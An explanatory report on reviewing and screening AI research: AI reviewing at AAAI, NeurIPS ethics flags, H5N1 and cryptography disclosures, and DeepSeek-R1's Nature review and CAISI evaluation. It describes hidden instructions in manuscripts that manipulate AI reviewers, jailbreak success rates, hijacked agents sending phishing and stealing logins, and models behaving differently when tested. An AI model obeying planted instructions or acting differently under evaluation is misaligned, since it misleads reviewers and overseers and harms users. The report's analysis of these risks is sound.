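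Every paper got an AI review, so there was no control group, and the survey cannot show whether the AI reviews improved the conference's decisions. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. Authors may also have rated the AI reviews more favorably because those reviews carried no score.

OpenAI donated the computing credits for the AAAI reviews, and the system ran on its GPT-5 model. If a conference used the same system to review a paper on the safety of OpenAI's models, one of the reviewers would be OpenAI's own product. The conference could avoid this by using a competitor's model, but the competitor would also have an interest in the outcome.

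### Lenient verdicts and hidden instructions

An AI model that finds real flaws may still recommend acceptance. Verma led a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference on computational linguistics, using the conference's guidelines. Four models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Verma did not tell the models how selective to be, and a target would probably have made them stricter. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, the result supports AAAI's decision to leave scores and recommendations to people.

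Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer with hidden instructions in the manuscript, such as a request for a favourable review, which a language model would read but a person would not notice. Porsdam Mann and colleagues list this as a known weakness of AI reviewing. Teo and colleagues tested AI reviewers on manipulated submissions and found that the reviewers, including their own system, were still vulnerable.

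Hidden instructions are clear misconduct once someone finds them. It is harder to object to an author who writes what AI reviewers rate highly, as some respondents to the AAAI survey expected authors to do. A frontier developer could repeatedly run a draft safety report through the likely AI reviewers and revise it until they flagged no more problems. An honest company might do the same to catch its mistakes. The final report would look equally good in both cases, so an outsider could learn little about the model from those reviewers' approval.

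### Whether review improves papers

Peer review can be useful even when its decisions are inconsistent. Two committees may disagree about whether to accept a paper, but the authors can still improve it by following either committee's advice.

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* describes a randomised trial among Spanish medical reviewers. Adding an expert in research methods to the reviewers improved the final papers, according to assessors who did not know which papers had received the extra review. Suggesting a checklist to the reviewers had no statistically significant effect, though the researchers could not tell how many had used it. If the same holds for AI, adding a referee who has tested models for dangerous abilities would improve a safety paper more than giving the usual referees a checklist.

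Other evidence on peer review is weaker than one might expect for such an old institution. *Peer Review* cites a 2003 Cochrane review that found little evidence that peer review by journals ensures the quality of biomedical research. There were few trials to draw on, so this does not mean that peer review fails. Journals would find it hard to run the obvious experiment, which is to publish a random selection of papers without peer review and compare them with reviewed papers.

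Reviewers also keep weak work out. In the 2014 experiment, both committees rejected the same 101 of the 166 papers, far more than they disagreed about. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe many failings of peer review but warn against concluding that it doesn't work. They would compare AI-assisted review with the record of human reviewers rather than with an ideal.

Peer review can improve a safety paper even when the referees cannot tell whether its main claim is true. They can ask how many attempts a model had at a dangerous task, whether the developer ran other tests, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The answers give later readers more to check. Referees have already prompted changes to the DeepSeek-R1 paper.

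## Attempts to screen research for harm before publication

Conferences, funders and governments have tried to identify harmful research before publication, and several have reported how much of it they stopped or changed.

### Ethics review at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS began asking authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, including possible harms and benefits to society. Reviewers could not reject a paper over the statement alone, but they could flag ethical concerns. The organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to people who knew about AI ethics. The program chairs then rejected four of the 13 on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset.

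A year later, the conference replaced the statement with a checklist and recruited a larger group of ethics reviewers. Most of the issues they raised in 2021 were too minor to prevent publication, according to NeurIPS. The ethics review chairs and program chairs settled the serious cases, accepting a few papers conditionally and rejecting one.

Reviewers usually flag a paper for ethics review in the first round of reviews, though an area chair or program chair can flag it later. In 2024, NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers and allowed 12 days in July for reviews in the main track. Emergency reviews of papers flagged late continued through August.

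Flags are far more common than rejections. NeurIPS (2022) counted 419 flagged papers in the main track that year, of which 103 had no apparent ethical issue, and 81 in the datasets and benchmarks track, of which 50 had none. In 2023, the latest year with available totals, reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.77% of submissions. The rate in 2022 was 4.37%, based on NeurIPS' later count of 474 flagged papers. Reviewers also flag papers by mistake at ACL Rolling Review, which serves computational linguistics conferences. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warn that a substantial number of flags wrongly concern a missing section or a badly completed checklist.

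The conference probably also misses many papers that would worry somebody. In 2021, the duplicate committees flagged 23 and 22 of the same 882 papers, and both flagged three of them. If each committee had flagged papers at random from the same pool of worrying papers, that pool would contain about 23 × 22 / 3 ≈ 169 papers, or 19% of the total. This estimate is too high if many flags were mistakes, and too low if both committees noticed the same obvious cases.

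In the datasets track, ethics reviewers handled issues such as consent, privacy and data taken from websites. Authors can often fix these problems by changing a dataset or explaining how they collected it. If the danger lies in the paper's main finding, they may be unable to fix it, and the program chairs can only keep the paper out of the proceedings, which doesn't remove a preprint that is already online.

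### Stanford's condition on grant money

Stanford University moved the check earlier, to when researchers apply for funding. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Michael Bernstein explains that the boards that review research on human subjects are explicitly barred from considering its long-range effects on society. Many AI projects never go before such a board, but they do need funding.

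*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a review that researchers must complete before they receive money from a participating grant programme. Applicants write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and to particular groups, and say what they will do about each risk. A panel of faculty from different disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes.

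In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals to Stanford's AI institute, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked for further work on 16, including all six large ones. Everyone who answered a survey afterwards was willing to go through the process again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project. The Stanford Daily reported that 67% of those asked for further work thought so.

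The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval around the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. The respondents may also have wanted more grants from the same programme, which would have given them a reason to be polite. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure whether the projects did less harm. Still, researchers can drop a risky part of a study much more easily before they collect data than after they finish the paper. In a 2024 response to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI described the administrative challenges of running the process and how it had changed the process since 2020.

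A frontier developer does not apply for grants, so the nearest equivalent to grant review would be a review before the company commits computing power to a training run. The company would have to agree to this review, or a government would have to require it.

### The H5N1 papers

The best-known dispute over whether to publish dangerous research was in virology. By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. With money from the US National Institutes of Health, each team made an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. Fouchier also described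 his team's work at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. In December 2011, the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding, but the editors were willing to consider following it if the government could give the details to scientists with a legitimate need, such as those monitoring wild viruses for dangerous changes. Officials did not set up a system for this in time.

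In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which they later extended to about a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and new information about the risks and benefits. This time it supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the main results of Fouchier's. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

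The review changed the manuscripts and delayed publication by several months. But the laboratories had the viruses before any editor saw a paper, so withholding the methods could not have prevented an accidental leak. The first good opportunity to stop or redesign the experiments was when the teams applied for funding.

The US government drew much the same lesson. In March 2012, while the board was reconsidering the papers, it issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. A broader 2024 policy told researchers and their institutions to identify risky projects before starting them and agree on safeguards with the funder.

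That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered a pause in federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible in ways that could endanger the public, and told officials to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Under the order, institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The order also called for a strategy on research done without federal money. Officials have no grants to withhold in those cases, and they would have the same problem with frontier AI developers.

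### Staged release, from GPT-2 to Astra

AI companies can publish a paper about a model while withholding the model itself. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

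OpenAI used the nine months to study how people might misuse the model and to work with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so releasing the full version seemed to add little risk of this kind. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This cannot show that the delay prevented harm, since the full model might have done little damage if released in February. The delay also could not have lasted much longer. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

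A company can now let people use a model over the internet without handing over its parameters. This lets it restrict particular abilities, watch for misuse and cut off a customer, none of which OpenAI could do once people had downloaded GPT-2. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in this way. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The developer decides when each stage of such a release ends.

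### AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

Restricting access to a model is not enough when a discovery it has made is itself dangerous. This happened in 2026 in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure.

HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers entered it in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to find signatures that would withstand quantum computers. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of slides on the episode, describes HAWK as seen by many as the successor to Falcon, an earlier NIST choice. HAWK survived two years of expert review. Then, in about 60 hours, Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found a weakness that effectively halved its key strength.

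Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its result in June, consulted academics, and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners before publishing on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026), an outside cryptographer reported within about five hours that the result was correct, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the first public post. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers had confirmed the result themselves, and Qtonic Quantum notes that the 17 hours were not the time they took to evaluate it.

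Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, so publishing the weakness carried little risk. Outsiders could also check it easily by running Anthropic's demonstration code. A second result, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, was much harder to check. The model found it in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Anthropic expects that human checking may become the bottleneck as models produce more such work.

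Anthropic also consulted outsiders before it published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. On 16 November, it shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body of 21 cryptographers who advise on disclosing such findings. *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the group is independent of Anthropic. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), released with the papers on 30 November, concluded that the one new attack would take vastly more computation against the current standards than the best earlier attacks. The group expected the attack to improve but recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

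The companies handled another set of findings very differently. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the US government since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately.

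The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to Barrett (2026), *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

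In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also planned to add safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

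### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure of weaknesses but opposes slowing the research that looks for them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptographers trust their systems because many people have openly tried to break them. It also argues that a pause would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, because nobody can assume that new mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. The article mentions that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on that.

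The main disagreement is over how soon somebody else would find the same weaknesses. Two companies found theirs separately within months, which supports Goldwasser. But both had unreleased models that most of the world lacks, and a government without one might need much longer. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. If they are right, more research could give a thief more useful material to steal, and the case for a pause is stronger than Goldwasser allows. However, a developer that stopped testing would know less about how its next model could help criminals after release.

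### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Secrecy gives defenders time to move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, and large organisations with old equipment may well take longer. Publishing the methods now would help attackers while systems are most vulnerable. Defenders can make a good start without the details, because the new standards rest on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Flu scientists in 2012 had no comparable replacement, and those monitoring wild viruses could use the details that the board wanted to withhold.

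But the secrecy does hurt defenders. A hospital or bank cannot replace all its systems at once and would like to know which to replace first, but the companies have not named the affected algorithms. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint statement by three federal bodies on the same day described no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Switching to a new standard also does not protect encrypted data that an adversary has already copied. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, points out that some data collected today could still be damaging if someone decrypted it in ten years.

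Independent checking of the withheld discovery is also much weaker than it was with HAWK, where any cryptographer could run the code. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. This is useful confirmation from outside the companies, but the centre learned of the discovery from the NSA and has not published an assessment that others could examine. Both companies are also preparing to sell shares to the public, and have reasons to appear technically impressive as well as safe.

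Government secrecy can also hide the review. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the US government can stop releases, which no journal or conference can do. But outsiders cannot tell which models it stopped, what standard it used or whether it treated rival companies alike.

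A group such as CIRG could examine the withheld findings and publish its verdict without the method. It could also tell defenders which systems to replace first, if naming them would not help attackers too much. Similarly, developers can share the sensitive details of safety papers with selected readers and publish the rest. But each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Martin reports that rumours built up for two weeks before Anthropic published its lattice papers, and a cryptographer posted online about having seen a "very significant" result. The cryptographer noted that the result did not concern RSA, a widely used encryption method, but false claims that somebody had broken RSA spread anyway.

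## Frontier AI work that went through journal review

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released its R1 model and a preprint about it in January 2025. Eight specialists reviewed the paper for *Nature*, which published a revised version on 17 September along with their reports and DeepSeek's replies. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Its review is the best direct evidence of what journal referees can do about the safety of such a model, but it is only one case, and an unusually open one because anybody could download R1 and test it.

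R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers a question. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem several times and a program rewards the attempts that reach the correct answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that this training raised an early version's score from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students.

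### What the referees asked about

A score like that means little if the model's training data included the test questions and answers, a problem known as contamination. The referees asked whether this had happened. Guo and colleagues replied that they had filtered out any training text that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution. The filter removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. They admit that it misses paraphrased questions, so benchmarks released before 2024 may still be contaminated.

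The authors also tested R1 on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 79.8% for the 2024 competition, a difference of less than one question out of 15. If it had memorised the earlier answers, its score would probably have dropped much more. Peer review is most useful in cases like this, where the referees have a specific doubt and the authors can settle most of it with an easy test that anyone with the model can repeat.

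Media reports had suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, and this claim was harder to settle. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. The company did not publish the training data. Lewis Tunstall, a referee and an engineer at Hugging Face, relied partly on experiments outside the review. He told Scientific American that he could not be 100% sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested it could work without OpenAI's examples.

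Guo and colleagues tested whether their method needs copied reasoning by applying the same kind of training to a small model released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model came out. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version tuned by the small model's developers. The method can evidently work without copied reasoning, but this doesn't quite prove that R1 was trained on none, since only its training data could show that.

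The review led to smaller changes too. DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human, although the expanded paper still describes an "aha moment" in training. DeepSeek also clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. The supplement reported for the first time that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

### DeepSeek's safety tests

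The referees pointed out that the manuscript had too little information about safety. For example, it did not estimate how easily somebody could build on R1 to create an unsafe model, according to *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), a Nature editorial that accompanied the paper. DeepSeek then added a section on how it had evaluated R1's safety and how R1 compared with rival models.

For the main test, DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, such as cybercrime, self-harm and privacy violations, and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions in all. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each reply as safe, unsafe or a refusal. People also checked a sample of the replies and agreed with GPT-4o more than 95% of the time.

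DeepSeek then combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreaks, instructions designed to get round a model's safety training. It tested R1 alone and with the filter used in its chatbot service. The filter looks for keywords in the user's messages. If it finds any, the conversation goes to another DeepSeek model, whose output determines whether the reply is retracted.

| Model | Unsafe replies, plain questions | Unsafe replies, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
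|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

The two R1 rows describe the same model with and without a filter. DeepSeek's own service includes the filter, but people who download R1 don't get one unless they build it. Guo and colleagues recommend that other companies offering R1 add a similar filter, but a criminal running the model privately would not follow this advice.

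The comparison with other companies is a little unfair to R1 without its filter, because DeepSeek tested those companies' models with whatever filters they had. The result for R1 with its filter may make it look safer than it is. The filter did better on jailbroken questions than on plain ones, perhaps because the jailbreaks contained more of its keywords. DeepSeek did not report a test against attackers who knew how the filter worked and chose their words to avoid it.

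Readers could easily miss the 85.9%, which appears only in the supplement. The main text concludes that R1's inherent safety is "generally at a moderate level", comparable to GPT-4o. That is fair for plain questions and for a separate test in 50 languages, where R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and GPT-4o scored 75.2%. But with jailbreaks, R1 without the filter gave nearly three times as many unsafe replies as GPT-4o. The main text warns that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, but it gives no rate. A referee could have asked for the rate to appear beside the conclusion, since both were in the manuscript.

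One of the referees' questions also went largely unanswered. The paper acknowledges that further training could compromise a public model's safety protections, but none of the tests in its safety section measured how much training this would take or how dangerous the result would be.

### The case for peer review of AI models

*Nature*'s editorial argues that AI companies should submit their models for peer review. Information flows one way in a company's own technical report. In peer review, outside experts can ask questions and request more evidence, and an editor independent of both sides oversees the exchange. The editorial also says review would help counter bias in companies' evaluations of their own models, since a developer can choose the benchmarks that make its model look best. Companies would have to support their claims with evidence, but could still keep their secrets.

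The contamination question supports this argument well, because DeepSeek had chosen its benchmarks, outsiders doubted the scores, and the company had to answer with a test whose questions it could not have known in advance. The safety section is weaker evidence. The referees got DeepSeek to report on safety, but DeepSeek wrote most of the questions and ran the tests itself, except for four public benchmarks whose results came from an independent Stanford site. The editor was independent of DeepSeek, though a journal that wants AI companies to submit papers has its own reason to recommend peer review.

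Publishing the referees' reports makes it easier to judge how much the review achieved, because readers can see which questions the authors answered with new data and which with only reassurance. *Nature* had offered authors the option of publishing these reports since 2020. In June 2025, it announced that it would publish the reports and replies automatically for every research paper submitted from then on (Nature, 2025). System cards have no equivalent, so readers do not know what a developer's own staff objected to before publication.

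Some people expected other companies to follow. Zhu Xiaohu, an AI safety researcher in Shanghai, said in *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025) that the R1 paper would become "a template". More than a year later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still launch their main models with reports they wrote themselves.

### The published critique

A commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* argued that the R1 paper fell short of the standards for high-impact science even after review. The commentary's author, a researcher in AI governance, explains the objections in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. In the R1 paper's main text, DeepSeek said only that the training data came from the internet, and in the 83-page supplement it did not say which sources it had used, how it had collected the data, or whether there were copyright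 problems. The critic also objected that the safety tests were all static and that the paper did not discuss who is responsible if the model produces something harmful.

The objection about data is the strongest. The supplement gives the number of examples used in the later stages of training and describes the base model's data as web pages and e-books, but nobody could use that to reconstruct the data or check it for contamination or text generated by OpenAI's models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek zero on its first ten items, all of which concern where training data comes from, even though the Stanford researchers had the supplement. A journal could require disclosure, but a company worried about copyright lawsuits might then not submit.

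The critic is partly right to call the tests static. That description may understate DeepSeek's use of attacks, but DeepSeek drew them from a fixed collection, and a real attacker who fails will try something else. Referees could have asked for a test in which people spend a set number of hours trying to break the model, as many security teams do.

The complaint about responsibility is less convincing against this paper. Authors can say how they will respond to reported problems, but courts and legislators decide who is liable. The commentary also recommends independent auditing, which goes well beyond what journals normally offer.

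### Testing the model itself

On 30 September 2025, 13 days after the paper came out, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It compared R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, including private ones that developers could not have trained on. The results are in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

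R1-0528, which CAISI called DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. In CAISI's tests, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment.

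| | Referees, with DeepSeek's replies | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Worked from | The manuscript and written answers | The models, run by CAISI |
| Inflated scores | New test on AIME 2025 | Private benchmarks |
| Jailbreaks | 85.9% unsafe replies from R1 alone, 4.3% with filter | 94% compliance from R1-0528 |
| Hijacked agents | No test | 12 times likelier than American models |
| Training method | Described in detail | Not part of the evaluation |
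| Source of training data | Described in general terms | Not part of the evaluation |

The gap between the 85.9% and the 94% isn't meaningful, because the figures come from different questions, jailbreaks and versions of R1. CAISI was not neutral. A presidential plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Secretary of Commerce announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates". DeepSeek, by contrast, had an interest in making R1 look safe. Since both still found that jailbreaks nearly always work on R1, the finding is probably right.

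The comparison with American models is less certain. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the filter played no part. Three of the four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4) do not have public weights, so their developers' filters may account for some of the difference. This matters little to a company that plans to run R1 on its own computers, but one choosing between DeepSeek's paid service and OpenAI's would need a different test.

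CAISI also checked developers' benchmark claims and found that their own software engineering scores tended to be higher than the ones it measured, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The researchers attributed the gap to chance and to differences in tools and computing budgets, among other things. Such gaps can arise without dishonesty, and a referee who reads a plausible score in a manuscript would have no reason to doubt it.

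A referee could in principle have downloaded R1 and tested it too. But R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware, and journals don't usually give unpaid reviewers a computing budget. CAISI had staff, hardware and private tests, but it could not have learned from the model alone how DeepSeek had filtered its training data or what it had spent, details that referees got by asking.

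### What came too late

By the time *Nature* published the paper on DeepSeek's R1, people had downloaded the model from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, and neither DeepSeek nor the journal could recall those copies. If the referees had concluded that R1 was too dangerous to release, the journal could have rejected the paper, but the model would have remained available and the public would not have had the paper's safety section.

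The safety section came after R1's release. It includes benchmark results recorded in April 2025 and comparisons with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February. A hospital or software company that adopted R1 in its first weeks did so without the jailbreak results or the advice to install a filter. DeepSeek had released R1-0528 in May, so the *Nature* paper gave a detailed account of a version that the company had already updated.

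CAISI was no faster with R1, but testers can move on to the next model more easily because they can reuse their tests. CAISI has since evaluated DeepSeek V4, which it placed about eight months behind the leading American models, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model with downloadable weights, released in June 2026. NIST reports that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak and hijack than the other such Chinese models it had tested, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. A company deciding whether to use GLM-5.2 would learn more from this evaluation than from a journal article about the model's predecessor.

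### Proprietary models and safety research in journals

A company can have a model peer reviewed without releasing it, as Google did with Med-PaLM, a language model for medical questions. *Nature* published the paper in 2023. Google tested the model on medical exam questions and had clinicians rate its longer answers for accuracy and possible harm. The company kept the weights private, citing the risk of unmonitored use in medicine. In its editorial, *Nature* cites Med-PaLM in response to companies that worry about protecting their secrets.

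Reviewing Med-PaLM was easier in some respects than reviewing a frontier model's safety would be. Med-PaLM had one main use, doctors already know what a harmful medical answer looks like, and Google did not claim that the model was ready to treat patients. Readers still had to trust Google's account of the tests. Other laboratories could try R1's method and CAISI could run its weights, but neither would have been possible with Med-PaLM without Google's help.

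Journals can also review safety research that is not tied to one product release. For example, *Nature* has published the finding that language models trained to write insecure code may also give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The effect did not appear when the training examples included a request for insecure code. Referees can suggest control experiments for such a claim, and other researchers can repeat the training on models they have downloaded. Months of review matter less in this case because the finding may apply to future models.

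### Why a proof is easier to check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. No journal had reviewed the manuscripts before OpenAI posted them. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

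Lean is a programming language for mathematics. An author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and earlier results. The program rejects a step with the wrong sign, whether the author is a professor, a company or an AI model.

A reader still has to check that the theorem in Lean means what the paper says in English. Somebody could slip in an extra assumption, or define a term so narrowly that nothing fits it, which would make the proof valid but worthless. But the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, and a mathematician can read them without seeing how the model found the answer. The other 55% of the manuscripts, about 400, need human readers to follow the argument, much as in ordinary peer review.

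A proof also remains valid however many failed attempts came before it. OpenAI's model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it made no reported progress on most of them. But in safety testing, a reported pass means little if the developer leaves out the failures.

Nobody knows how to write "this model is safe" in Lean, either. It would need an exact definition of harm, a description of everyone who might use the model and everything they might connect it to, and a way to reason about billions of parameters. Engineers can prove narrower things about software, such as that a program never writes to certain files. Such a proof could support a safety claim, but it would not cover what a user does with the model's advice.

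Developers therefore rely on tests, and a test covers only a sample of what could happen. Suppose R1 had given no unsafe reply to any of DeepSeek's 1,120 questions. If p is the true rate of unsafe replies to questions like these, the chance of such a perfect result is

(1 − p)<sup>1120</sup>

The chance of a perfect result is 5% when p, the rate of unsafe replies, is about 0.27%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect result is therefore compatible with about 2,700 unsafe replies per million similar questions. This estimate assumes that users pick their questions at random from the same pool. But an attacker looks for questions that produce unsafe replies, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

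It is much easier to check that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it or show it to the developer privately, and anyone with access to the model can try it. Cryptographers are familiar with this imbalance. A single attack was enough to defeat HAWK, but two years of expert review had still provided some evidence of its security, because its design was public and anyone could try to break it. When a developer keeps its model private, a referee who reads that nobody managed to break it also has to ask who tried, for how long, and with what access.

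## How much published safety reports let an outsider check

Readers of a system card usually cannot question the developer the way *Nature*'s referees questioned DeepSeek, so what they can check depends on what the developer chose to include. Several research groups have compared developers' documents with lists of what a reader would need.

### Reports on chemical and biological tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. After consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies, they settled on 28 criteria. These cover what threat the test addresses, how it was built and marked, how testers drew out the model's abilities, what the model scored, what that score is compared with, and how the developer interprets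 the result.

A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and no points otherwise. For example, a developer gets half a point for saying whether a test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For the full point, it must also give the score that would provide this evidence, explain why, and say whether it chose that score before running the test. A developer may leave out hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement.

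Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out between April and June 2025 and were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly satisfied somewhere in the three reports, eight of them fully. The reporting on any single test satisfied fewer. The o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only eight of 22 for a set of questions on biological risk. The highest count for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and five of 19 in the Gemini report.

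None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

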